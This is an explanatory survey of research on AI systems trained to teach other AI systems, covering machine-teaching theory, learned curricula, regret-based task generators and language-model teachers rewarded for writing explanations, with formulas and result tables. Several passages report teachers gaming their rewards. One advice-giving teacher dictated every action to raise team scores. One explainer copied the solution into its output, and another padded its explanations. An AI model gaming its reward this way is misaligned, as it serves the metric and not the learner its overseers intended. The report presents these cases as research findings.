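# Training AI systems to teach other AI systems: whether it accelerates learning, and the risks of loops that speed themselves up

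## What does it mean to teach a machine to learn, and when does learning accelerate?

Machine learning builds computer systems that improve at a task by adjusting to examples or feedback, without a programmer writing out the solution. People usually choose the examples, their order and the rule by which the system adjusts. In a growing body of research, a second machine-learning system makes some of these choices. The system that learns the task is called the student, and the one that chooses or produces its learning material is the teacher. The teacher can also learn to teach, usually by earning a reward when its students improve. Since a student could later teach a successor, learning might get faster with each generation, an idea researchers have pursued since the 1980s.

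### How a neural network learns

Most of these systems are neural networks: layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Every connection between units has a strength, its weight. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science of general-purpose AI, explains, training changes those weights when the network makes mistakes. A loss function condenses the mistakes into a single number, and lower is better. The training program computes the gradient, meaning how steeply the loss would rise if each weight grew a little, and then moves every weight a small step the other way:

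$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss on a batch of examples and α for the step size. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. Training repeats this update thousands or millions of times. Most of what a teacher can do is change which examples enter L, how L scores them, how large α is, or the update rule as a whole.

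A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first pretrain it on enormous amounts of text, which gives it general knowledge of language but not the habit of answering questions. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant or reasoner, partly through imitation of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model is given a reward, which is a number that scores what it did, but no correct answer. Training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the scoring by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code.

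*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out that recognising a good output is typically easier than producing one. This makes reinforcement learning useful, and it also lets us train AI teachers without knowing what the ideal lesson looks like, as long as we can measure whether the student improved.

### Four arrangements of student and teacher

In *Learning to Teach*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2018) used several methods to train a network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of labelled images. Their experiment covers three of the four arrangements that matter here.

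A student learning alone receives the images in random batches and trains on all of them.

A fixed teacher filters each batch with a rule that people wrote in advance. Fan and colleagues used self-paced learning, which drops the images with the largest loss. It drops almost the whole batch at first, then fewer and fewer images until the student trains on everything. The rule stays the same however well or badly its students do. Distillation, which trains a student on the outputs of a more capable model, usually counts as a fixed teacher too, because the larger model's own training did not reward it for teaching, even if it is excellent at the task.

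A trained teacher replaces the hand-written rule with a model that learns. *Learning to Teach* used a small three-layer network. For each image, the network took in features such as the label, the student's current loss on that image and the number of batches so far, then output a decision to keep or drop the image. At the end of the student's training, the teacher received a reward of −log(t/T), where t is the batch at which the student first passed a set accuracy on held-out images and T is the maximum number of batches. With natural logarithms, the reward is about 0.7 if the student reaches that accuracy in half the allowed batches and 2.3 if it needs only a tenth of them. The researchers trained the teacher on one half of MNIST, froze it, and used it to teach a new student on the other half. That student reached 96% accuracy with roughly 45% of the training images that a network without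 a teacher needed. Unlike the hand-written rule, the teacher dropped more of the easy images as training went on and tended to keep the hard ones.

In the remaining arrangement, a chain, each student becomes the next teacher. The digit example cannot form a chain. A network that has learned to read digits has learned nothing about selecting images for another network, so its progress cannot improve the next round of teaching. A chain needs students whose new ability is useful for teaching. Language models are the obvious candidates, because the same model can solve a problem, explain the solution and write another problem.

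In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 300 million parameters partly on the output of an earlier model of the same design. The student ended with a lower loss than its teacher, which they called surprising. The result covers only one round of teaching, so it leaves open whether a third and a fourth model would gain as much again.

### The inner and the outer loop

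Training a teacher puts one learning process inside another. The inner loop is the student's training. The outer loop is the slower training of whatever guides the student. Researchers call the whole thing meta-learning: training on many learning problems so that later learning is faster or better. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that van Duijn and colleagues use,

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} L_{\text{test}}\big(\theta^*(\omega)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\, \omega)$$

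The right-hand part is the inner loop, where the student, under guidance ω, finds the weights that best fit its training data. The left-hand part is the outer loop, which looks for the guidance whose students do best on fresh test data. The outer loop can also target the inner algorithm's learning speed instead of final quality, which the survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) lists as an equally legitimate goal.

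Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Teaching*, built a teacher of that sort. It lost one point for every step at which the student was still below a target score, and it also gained or lost points equal to the change in the student's score at that step. The penalty alone favours speed. The added term helps the teacher learn which of its actions helped, without changing which teaching strategy is best overall. In one experiment the teacher learned to adjust the student's step size on artificial problems, and the researchers then tested it on real images. It beat the best constant step size on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, even with a type of student network it had not trained with. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best constant step size did better. Lewandowski and colleagues suspect that the artificial problems lacked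 the difficulties of CIFAR-10. An outer loop learns to teach the kinds of problem it has practised on, so how well it teaches other kinds has to be tested each time.

The outer loop also requires a lot of training. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) contrasts an inner loop that needs few samples with an outer loop that needs many. In *Learning to Teach*, the teacher receives its reward only when a student has finished training, so each piece of feedback requires a complete training run.

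### Three measures of learning speed

Learning speed is improvement per unit of data, compute (the number of calculations) or time. Two public contests measure it differently. *q0* (2026) describes the Slowrun challenge, in which every entrant trains on the same 100 million tokens with no limit on compute or time, and the lowest loss wins. The NanoGPT Speedrun gives every entrant eight graphics processors and a loss that the language model must reach, and the shortest time wins. *Aster* (2026) reports that entrants had cut that time from 45 minutes to 96.8 seconds before an AI system cut another 1.6 seconds by tuning how the program uses the processors and their memory. Changes like that shorten the training run, but the network needs as much text as before, so it learns faster per unit of time but not per unit of data.

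A training method can reduce the amount of data a model needs while increasing the compute. Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens of text but set no limit on compute. Their best recipe goes over the same text many times, pushes the weights strongly towards small values to prevent memorisation, and averages the predictions of many separately trained models. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. This estimate is for the limit in which the size and number of models grow endlessly, so the compute required also grows without bound. Developers might still accept this because, by the paper's figures, the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold.

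Time and compute come apart over batch size, the amount of data behind each update. A larger batch gives a more reliable gradient, and many chips can work on it side by side, so training takes fewer updates. Beyond some point the extra examples mostly repeat what the others already showed. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found that a formula from earlier work describes this trade-off well, except at very small batches. For a batch size B, the tokens D and the updates S that a model needs to reach a given loss are

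$$D = D_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right), \qquad S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right)$$

At the critical batch size B<sub>crit</sub>, training takes twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of updates. Making the batch four times as large raises the tokens to 5 times their minimum but only lowers the updates to 1.25 times theirs. If additional chips keep each update as short as before, the run ends 37.5% sooner but uses 2.5 times the compute. Scheduling the batch size well avoids some of this waste. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) describes a run that started with small batches, enlarged them during training, and reached a slightly better loss with 43% fewer updates.

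A teacher that reduces the data a student needs may not reduce the total compute, because choosing examples also takes compute. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, trained more than 600 language models on examples picked by various methods. The most elaborate method computes a gradient for every candidate example, which takes about as much work as training on it. Such methods can get more out of each example, but they were almost never the best use of a given amount of compute once Yin and Rush included the compute used for selection. The 45% figure for MNIST also leaves out some of the work. It includes only the images the teacher kept, but the student had to process the rejected ones too, to supply the loss values on which the teacher based its choice. Fan and colleagues also plotted one student's progress on CIFAR-10 against elapsed time, and the taught student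 still learned faster, but that time did not include the teacher's own training.

### Faster learning and accelerating learning

Suppose each round of training takes 10 days and brings the same improvement. If a fixed teacher cuts each round to 5 days, learning speed by time doubles, but learning doesn't accelerate, because every later round also takes 5 days. Acceleration means that learning speed keeps rising from round to round, for instance because each round takes 20% less time than the one before. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the saving starts at 20% and halves each round (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on).

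| Days for | Fixed teacher | Each round 20% shorter | Saving halves each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Round 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Round 3 | 5 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Round 4 | 5 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Round 5 | 5 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Round 10 | 5 | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| Ten rounds together | 50 | 44.6 | 71.4 |

If the first round takes 10 days and each later round takes 20% less time than the one before, n rounds take 50 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) days. The total stays below 50 days however many rounds there are. This is not a realistic forecast, because the fortieth round would have to last less than two and a half minutes. Adding a step of fixed length to every round also removes the limit. For example, if every round includes a day of testing, a hundred rounds take at least a hundred days.

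With the halving saving, the rounds settle at about 6.5 days. The process accelerates for a while and then runs at a constant speed, and it never catches up with the plain fixed teacher. (The saving has to shrink quickly for this to happen. If it falls as 20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5%, a fifth divided by the number of savings so far, the rounds go on getting shorter without end, though their total length has no ceiling.)

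The accelerating process and the one that levels off both take 10 days for the first round and 8 for the second, so an experiment that compares one student with a teacher and one without cannot distinguish the two processes. A teacher that stays fixed after training, like the one in *Learning to Teach*, belongs in the fixed-teacher column however good it is, because nothing its students learn changes it. Only a chain, or an outer loop that keeps running, could produce the results in the middle column. Even then, if rounds get shorter because each one uses more chips, learning is accelerating when measured by time but may be slowing down when measured by compute.

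This report examines the evidence on whether an AI teacher speeds up learning after counting the resources the teacher itself requires, and whether any speed-up compounds, with each round making the next one faster.

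## How much can a teacher speed up a learner?

The largest speed-ups come from teachers that already have the answer. Theorists have studied such teachers since the early 1990s, and their results provide an upper limit for judging teachers that had to learn how to teach.

### The shortest possible lesson

How few labelled examples single out one rule from a list of candidates? Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, gave the question a precise form. They call each candidate rule a concept, meaning a function that labels every possible item positive or negative, and the whole list a concept class, C. A teaching sequence for a concept c is a series of labelled items that agrees with c and with no other concept in C. If T(c) stands for all such sequences, the teaching dimension is

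$$\mathrm{td}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\; \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|$$

In words: find the shortest sequence for each concept, then take the length for the concept that needs the longest one.

The sequence of examples has to work for every student whose answers always fit the examples it has seen, whatever algorithm the student runs. Goldman and Kearns added this condition to rule out collusion. Without it, teacher and student could agree in advance that showing item 17 means the answer is concept 17, so every lesson would need only one example.

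Even a perfect teacher is sometimes no help. For example, a learner might have to choose among 101 concepts that label 100 items. One concept labels every item positive, and each of the others labels a different single item negative. The teacher can teach any of those other 100 concepts with one example, its negative item. But the teacher has to show all 100 items to teach the all-positive concept, because each item rules out only one other concept. The teaching dimension, which is the number of examples needed for the hardest concept to teach, is therefore 100, the highest possible for 101 concepts. It would be 1 without the all-positive concept.

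Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, uses an example that is much more favorable to the teacher. The items are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label switches from negative to positive at some unknown point. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, calculate how many examples a student needs to locate that point to within 0.001.

If the examples arrive at random, the student knows only that the switch lies between the nearest examples on either side of it. After n examples, that gap is about 1/n on average, so the student needs on the order of 1,000 examples to get within 0.001. A student that can choose items and ask for their labels needs only about ten, because it can always ask about the middle of the remaining interval, and halving the interval ten times shrinks it to 1/1,024. A teacher that knows the switch point needs two examples. For a switch at 0.3,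 it can show 0.2995 as negative and 0.3005 as positive, and any switch point that fits both is within 0.001 of the truth. Two examples would also be enough for an error of one in a million, since the teacher only has to move them closer together.

The student needs 500 times fewer examples than it would with random ones because the teacher already knows the answer. A student asking yes-or-no questions would need about ten to identify one position among 1,000, while the teacher can convey it through where it places two examples. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a code in which the teacher encodes the target as training data and the student's learning algorithm decodes it. The two-example lesson therefore doesn't help find an answer the teacher doesn't know.

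The lesson also has to suit the student's learning algorithm. Suppose a student must learn the slope of a line through the origin. If it fits by ordinary least squares, one point on the line is enough. But many learning algorithms also penalise large weights, which makes the learned slope too small. With a true slope of 2 and a penalty of 0.5, the correct example x = 1, y = 2 produces a slope of 1.33. The teacher can correct for this by showing the false value y = 3, which produces a slope of exactly 2. A teacher that doesn't know the size of the penalty cannot teach the exact slope with any finite lesson, according to Zhu and colleagues, although it can estimate the penalty more closely by testing the student during the lesson.

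Zhu notes that finding the best lesson is NP-hard in general, meaning that the running time of every known method grows extremely fast with the size of the problem, though it is manageable for several simple linear students. He also describes a test in which people had to learn a boundary at 0.5. They reached 72.5% accuracy with a lesson computed from a model of human memory, against 69.8% with random examples. Accuracy and the number of examples are different measures, but this 2.7-point gain is much more modest than a 500-fold saving. The memory model is also only a rough description of the student.

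### Choosing the next example

A neural network does not pick a rule that fits all its examples at once. It moves its weights a little after each batch, so its teacher has to decide which example would help most at this moment. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, solved this for a student that takes one example at a time. Let θ be the student's current weights, θ* the target weights, α the step size and g the gradient of the loss on the chosen example. After the update, the squared distance to the target is

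$$\|\theta' - \theta^*\|^2 = \|\theta - \theta^*\|^2 + \alpha^2\|g\|^2 - 2\alpha\,\langle \theta - \theta^*,\, g\rangle$$

The teacher picks the example that minimises the sum of the last two terms. Liu and colleagues interpret ‖g‖² as the example's difficulty, because examples that the student gets badly wrong tend to have large gradients, and the inner product as its usefulness, because it is large when the update points towards the target. Early in training the gradients are large, so the squared term matters more and the teacher picks easy examples. Near the target the gradients are small, so usefulness matters more and the teacher often picks harder ones. On MNIST digits the teacher did move from easy to hard examples, although its rule doesn't specify an order.

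Suppose a student with a single weight has to learn y = 2x, with a squared-error loss, a step size of 0.1 and examples in which x lies between −3 and 3. Each example multiplies the student's error by 1 − 0.1x². A teacher that always picks x = 3 removes 90% of the error with each example, so three examples reduce it to a thousandth of its initial value. Random examples remove 30% on average, so about 20 are needed to do the same. If the teacher could go slightly beyond the range, to x = 3.16, one example would remove almost all of the error. Random examples do fairly well here because the labels have no noise. With noisy labels, random examples push the weight in conflicting directions once it is close to the target, and the teacher's advantage grows.

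Liu and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, the number of examples the student needs to get within a distance ε of the target grows only with log(1/ε). Each further digit of accuracy therefore takes the same number of additional examples, which is the exponential speed-up. The student must be a linear model with a fixed step size, the slope of its loss must stay within set bounds, and the teacher must be free to make up any example below a certain size, with any label. A second version of the proof covers a teacher that selects from a fixed pool, if the pool contains enough different directions and the teacher can scale examples up or down. Most of the experiments used a pool without scaling, so neither version covers them.

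The students in those experiments still converged faster than students that received random examples, in telling apart two MNIST digits and training the last layer of a network on CIFAR-10. On artificial data, Liu and colleagues also ran ordinary training on just the examples the teacher had picked. This training was slower than following the teacher's sequence, so the order of the examples mattered as well as their selection.

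All of this assumes that the teacher has the target weights. For CIFAR-10, the researchers obtained them by first training the whole network in the ordinary way. The strongest version of the teacher also needs the student's current weights, loss, step size and internal representation of the examples. *Iterative Machine Teaching without Teachers* (2020) suggests estimating the target from labelled data, and a student's starting weights from its first answers. Liu and colleagues built a weaker teacher that sees only the student's outputs and trains its own imitation of the student. On MNIST, it was nearly as fast as the teacher with full access. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) takes this approach further. But even the imitating teacher had a target, so the method is suited to copying a finished network into a smaller one and can't help teach a skill that no available model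 has.

### Teachers that start without the answer

At the other extreme that Zhu and colleagues describe, the student is a black box. The teacher supplies training data and observes only how well the student does afterwards. Finding a good way to teach such a student requires a search, and most early work used reinforcement learning, which needs a state (what the teacher observes), an action (what it can change) and a reward.

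In *Learning to Teach*, the state describes the image, the student's progress so far and how the student currently handles that image. The action is to keep or drop the image, and the reward r, for speed, arrives once, at the end of the student's training. Fan and colleagues then adjusted the teacher's weights ω along

$$\nabla J(\omega) \approx \sum_t r\, \nabla_\omega \log \pi_\omega(a_t \mid s_t)$$

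where π is the probability the teacher gives to action a in state s. A fast run makes every decision in it more likely, including the bad ones. Only the average over many students separates good decisions from bad ones, which is why trained teachers need so many students to practise on.

Dropping examples changes the training even when they are chosen at random, so Fan and colleagues added a control that randomly discarded the same share of examples in each pass through the data. The trained teacher beat this control on all three tasks, so the gain came from which examples it kept. Compared with a student without a teacher, it saved about half the images on CIFAR-10, nearly as much as on MNIST. For IMDB, a collection of film reviews to sort into positive and negative, the paper reports 75%, but its wording could mean either the share of data used or the share saved.

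The IMDB teacher gave its student easy reviews before hard ones, unlike the teachers for the image tasks, so a single hand-written rule would have been wrong for either the reviews or the images. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the IMDB teacher for its student's final accuracy instead of speed. The student reached 89.46%, against 88.54% without a teacher and 88.80% with self-paced learning. The teachers also sped up students they had not trained with. One trained with a 32-layer network sped up a 110-layer network, and one trained with a simple network on MNIST sped up a convolutional network, a type built for images, on CIFAR-10.

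A teacher without the answer roughly halved the data needed, while a teacher with the answer could cut it 500-fold. The two problems differ greatly, and a student learns more from a photograph than from another random point far from the switch. But a reduction of roughly twofold is typical of trained teachers on ordinary datasets.

### Rewarding progress

A reward that arrives only after a whole training run is slow feedback. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) instead rewards the teacher after every batch. The teacher is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards are unknown and change over time. Each option is a task, such as copying sequences of a certain length. The teacher picks a task, the student trains on one batch of it, and the teacher's reward is the student's learning progress divided by the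 processing time. A short exercise that lowers the loss by 0.1 therefore outranks one that takes ten times as long and lowers it by 0.5. The algorithm picks tasks with high rewards more often, but it never stops sampling the others, because a task that is useless now may become the most useful one later.

Progress can mean several things. The simplest version is the drop in loss on the batch the student has just trained on:

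$$\nu = L(x, \theta) - L(x, \theta')$$

Here θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the update. This measure overstates how much the student has learned, since almost any update improves the loss on the examples used to compute it. Graves and colleagues also tried measuring improvement on a fresh batch x′ from the same task, and on a fresh batch from the final task that the student is supposed to master. The last of these is a grounded reward, meaning that it comes from measured improvement on the problems that matter. The others are proxy rewards, stand-ins that are easier to compute. Graves and colleagues point out, however, that the grounded reward is very noisy. It also gives no guidance early on, when the student cannot yet make progress on the hard task whatever it practises.

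In the best cases, the bandit halved the time a recurrent network needed to reach a satisfactory level. Choosing tasks uniformly at random was a surprisingly strong baseline. The bandit also carries over nothing it learns about teaching from one student to the next.

In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) chose tasks by the absolute value of the slope of the student's learning curve on each one, so that tasks on which the student was getting worse would also come up for practice. In the video game Minecraft, a student following this curriculum solved a maze that another student never solved by practising on it directly. Learning was about ten times as fast as with a uniform random choice among the same subtasks. This gain is much larger than on image datasets, probably because a student learns something from every labelled photograph but gets no reward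 in a hard maze unless it reaches the goal. Nearly all its practice on such a maze is therefore wasted.

*Reinforcement Teaching*, whose teacher adjusted step sizes for students on MNIST, also trained teachers to design curricula. In one experiment, the teacher could start a student at any of 11 positions in a maze, some of them completely walled off. The teacher learned to start the student near the goal and move the starting position further away as the student improved. Lewandowski and colleagues compared several rewards for such teachers in the maze, in a four-room grid world and on a simulated robot arm. The table shows the area under the student's learning curve, which is larger if the student learns faster or ends up performing better.

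| Reward for the teacher | Maze | Four rooms | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per step plus progress | 61.6 | 23.0 | 34.8 |
| Penalty per step only | 59.1 | 12.6 | 18.1 |
| Progress only, as in Matiisen and colleagues | 53.8 | 21.8 | 33.6 |
| The reward from *Learning to Teach* | 3.8 | 19.9 | 14.1 |

These are averages over ten runs, for a teacher that observes the student's actions. The reward from *Learning to Teach* worked well for training a teacher to select images but nearly failed in the maze. Rewarding progress alone did almost as well as the best reward on two of the three tasks, so most of the benefit on those two seems to come from telling the teacher promptly whether its last choice helped.

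What the teacher observes also matters. A student's weights describe it completely, but even the small network in one of these experiments had 19,000 of them, too many for the teacher to use effectively. Lewandowski and colleagues instead gave the teacher a sample of the student's inputs and outputs, compressed by another small network. They tested this on teachers that set the step size for Adam, a popular update rule that already adjusts its own steps well. After practising on 200 students, the teacher got a new student to the required accuracy in about 200 updates. A teacher with hand-picked features, like those in *Learning to Teach*, needed about 300, and an untrained teacher that acted at random needed more than 350. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the 200 practice students.

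### Advice between teammates

In *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* by Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2019), two agents learn a shared task from scratch and teach each other as they go, whereas the teachers described so far took no part in the task. Before each move, an agent can ask its teammate for advice, and the teammate can suggest an action or decline. Separate policies govern asking and advising. Training alternates between a phase in which the agents learn the task with the current advice policies and one in which the advice policies learn from how much the advice helped the other agent learn.

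The table gives the area under the learning curve in three small games. The researchers measured it with the advice switched off, so it reflects what the students had learned.

| | Repeated game | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 272 | 36 | 22 |
| Best hand-written advice rule | 244 | 39 | 51 |
| Trained advice, best reward | 443 | 71 | 79 |
| Trained advice, reward for measured task improvement | 405 | 21 | 6 |

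Trained advice made the area under the learning curve 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as it was with no teaching. Several hand-written rules did worse than no teaching, even with expert teachers. A rule that advises early and often scored 45 in the repeated game and 0 in the other two, because the student kept following advice and never learned to reach the goal.

The best reward was a crude signal that equaled 1 if the student's own estimate of its prospects rose above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A reward based on directly measured improvement at the task depended heavily on each student's random starting point, and it did badly in two of the games, as the last row shows. This agrees with what Graves and colleagues noted about their final task. Measuring improvement directly captures the right thing, but a teacher may need far more students before the signal stands out from the noise.

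Omidshafiei and colleagues also tried rewarding the teacher with the score the team earned while following its advice. The scores rose steadily, but the students performed poorly when the researchers took the advice away. The teacher had learned to dictate the best action every time, which earned points but left the student with no experience of other actions. A teacher's reward therefore has to depend on how the student performs alone.

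This experiment is also closer to a chain than the others, because both agents' advice policies went through repeated rounds of training. In the hallway game, the advice improved for about four to six rounds and then levelled off.

### Tasks with high regret

All these teachers select from material that people prepared. A teacher could also build the tasks itself, but it would need a reward that leads it to build useful ones. Rewarding it when the student fails does not work, because the easiest way to make a student fail is to build an impossible task, such as a maze with no exit. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) instead rewarded the teacher for regret, which is the gap between the best achievable score on a task and the student's score.

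Nobody knows the best achievable score on a freshly generated maze, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second student. The reward for the generator is

$$\text{regret} \approx \text{score of the second student} - \text{score of the first student}$$

The regret is 0 on a maze with no exit, because both students score 0, and close to 0 on a trivial maze, because both score highly. The generator gets the most reward for mazes that the second student can solve but the first cannot yet. As the first student catches up, those mazes stop producing reward, and the generator has to find new ones. In the experiments, the mazes grew more complex over time. Students trained on them did better on unfamiliar mazes than students trained on random mazes or on mazes from a generator rewarded only for lowering their score.

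Later methods replaced the second student with estimates of regret that took less computation. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that these estimates correlated with the student's success rate rather than its regret, so students spent much of their time on levels they had already mastered. On a simulated robot-navigation task, the leading methods did about as well as training on random levels.

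Rutherford and colleagues then tried a simpler method. They let the student attempt many randomly generated levels, estimated its success rate p on each, and trained it on those with the highest p(1 − p). This value is 0.25 for a level the student solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times in ten, and 0 for one it always or never solves. The only teaching was therefore the selection of moderately difficult levels. This method beat the regret-based methods on several tasks where an attempt either succeeds or fails.

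### How much does order matter?

The same doubt applies to ordinary datasets. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2021), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained image classifiers under thousands of different orderings. Some went from easy to hard, some from hard to easy, and some were random. All three kinds began with a small part of the dataset and added to it over time. On standard datasets, curricula brought only marginal benefits, and the random order did as well as the others or better. Any benefit came from the growing dataset. Comparing an easy-to-hard curriculum only with ordinary training would therefore wrongly attribute that benefit to the order.

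Wu and colleagues did find that easy-to-hard training helped when training time was short or some of the labels were wrong. The benefit when training time was short partly reconciles their result with the results for trained teachers. *Learning to Teach* mostly measured how soon a student reached a set accuracy, while *When Do Curricula Work?* mostly measured final accuracy. A teacher can halve the number of examples a student needs to reach 96% accuracy but make little difference to its final accuracy. On IMDB, where Fan and colleagues did measure final accuracy, the gain was under one percentage point.

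The experiments suggest that a teacher's advantage depends on how much of the student's random practice is wasted. In a maze where random wandering never finds the goal, a curriculum can determine whether the student learns at all. In a clean dataset of labelled images, almost every example is of some use, so it is hard to do much better than random order. This also limits how much better teachers could help, because once a teacher has removed most of the wasted practice, a more capable one has little left to improve unless it can supply something that was not in the data.

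### Curricula for language models

Language models can write new explanations and exercises, but developers also use curricula in the older sense of a choice among existing problems. In reinforcement learning for mathematics and code, developers can easily spot which problems are wasted practice. Common training methods have the model attempt a problem several times and reinforce the attempts that did better than average. If all attempts succeed or all fail, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

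Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, used a bandit much like the one of Graves and colleagues. Its options are categories of problems, sorted by type or difficulty. Its payoff is the average size of the advantage, the difference between an attempt's reward and the average reward for that problem. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a problem that the model solves with probability p has an average absolute advantage of

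$$p\,(1-p) + (1-p)\,p = 2p(1-p)$$

before any rescaling. This is twice the value that Rutherford and colleagues used to select levels, and it too peaks at a success rate of one half. The curriculum improved reasoning on planning, pattern-finding and mathematics problems, including test problems harder than those in training. *Actor-Curator* (2026) also trains language models with a bandit curriculum and ties the choice of problems to how much the model's policy improves.

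A curriculum has less room to help in pretraining, since nearly every passage of text teaches the model something. Order might still matter, and sorting takes almost no compute once the documents have quality scores, unlike the elaborate selection methods that Yin and Rush tested. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined why sorting text from low to high quality had helped so little in earlier work. Developers normally shrink the step size towards the end of training, so the best text arrives when the model's weights barely move. With a constant step size, the sorted order clearly beat a random one, but most of the advantage disappeared with the usual shrinking step size. The researchers then kept the sorted order, shrank the step size less and averaged the last few saved versions of the model. For models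 with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens, this raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over random order.

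## Can a language model be trained to explain?

Besides choosing among existing problems, a language model can write new material, such as the reasoning that leads from a problem to its solution. Several research groups have trained language models to write such explanations, rewarding them based on how the explanations affect a student.

### A reward for explaining

In distillation, student models often train on reasoning traces, in which a large model works through a problem. Developers usually trained that large model by reinforcement learning to solve hard problems, not to explain them. Small models are hard to train this way because they learn nothing from problems they never solve. Developers discard traces that end in a wrong answer and often have another model tidy up the rest.

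Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, avoided this difficulty by showing the teacher the solution together with the question. Their Reinforcement-Learned Teacher only has to write an explanation that connects the two. The training program shows the question and the explanation to a student model and computes how probable the student finds the known solution. Slightly simplified, the reward is

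$$r = \log \pi_\theta(s \mid q, e) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\omega(e \mid q, s)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(e \mid q)\big)$$

Here q is the question, s the solution and e the explanation. The teacher's probabilities are π<sub>ω</sub> and the student's are π<sub>θ</sub>. Both terms are averages per token, and the weight λ was 3.

The first term measures how well the student predicts the solution after reading the explanation. Its maximum is 0, which it reaches when the student gives every token of the solution a probability of 1. If each token gets a probability of 0.9, the term is −0.11, and at 0.3 it is −1.20. The teacher therefore gets a graded score even for an explanation that helps only a little.

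On its own, this term would reward the teacher for repeating the solution. Language models readily predict repeats of text they have just read, so if the explanation contains a copy of the solution, the student will assign the solution a probability close to 1. But a copy gives the student no method to use on other problems.

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, prevents this. For each token of the explanation, it measures how far the teacher's predictions differ from those of a student that has only the question and the explanation so far. The teacher can therefore state any result without a penalty once the student could have predicted it. Suppose the answer is 204 and the explanation opens with it. The teacher, which has the solution, might give "204" a probability of 0.9, while the student gives it 0.01. If we lump all other tokens together, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.01)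 + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99) ≈ 3.8, and λ triples the penalty. If the steps that lead to 204 come first, the student might also give it a probability of 0.9, and the divergence is then 0.

When the researchers removed the divergence term, the teacher learned to copy the solution. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on this teacher's output averaged 34.1% on three tests, compared with 39.2% without this training. Both terms also give a little extra weight to the worst token. Without that weight, the teacher padded its explanations, which reduced the effect of a few implausible steps on the average.

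### A small teacher against a large one

The teacher also had 7 billion parameters and trained on just under 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. Cetin and colleagues compared its unedited explanations with processed traces for the same problems from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. They trained students of two sizes on each kind of text, then tested them on AIME 2024 (an American mathematics competition), MATH 500 (other competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

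| Student | Training text | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | None | – | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| | R1 traces | 1,000 | 13.3 | 80.0 | 33.8 | 42.4 |
| | Trained teacher | 1,000 | 20.0 | 80.4 | 41.9 | 47.4 |
| | R1 traces | 17,000 | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| | Trained teacher | 17,000 | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| 32 billion | None | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 | 53.2 |
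| | R1 traces | 1,000 | 46.7 | 92.6 | 57.5 | 65.6 |
| | Trained teacher | 1,000 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 60.1 | 71.4 |
| | R1 traces | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 | 71.5 |
| | Trained teacher | 17,000 | 66.7 | 93.4 | 59.6 | 73.2 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and each student attempted each problem once, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. For the larger student with 17,000 examples, one problem accounts for 1.1 points of the 1.8-point lead in the average. A little over half of the smaller student's lead comes from GPQA Diamond, where it answered nine more of the 198 questions correctly. Leads this small could be due to chance, but even a tie would be notable because the other teacher is almost a hundred times larger.

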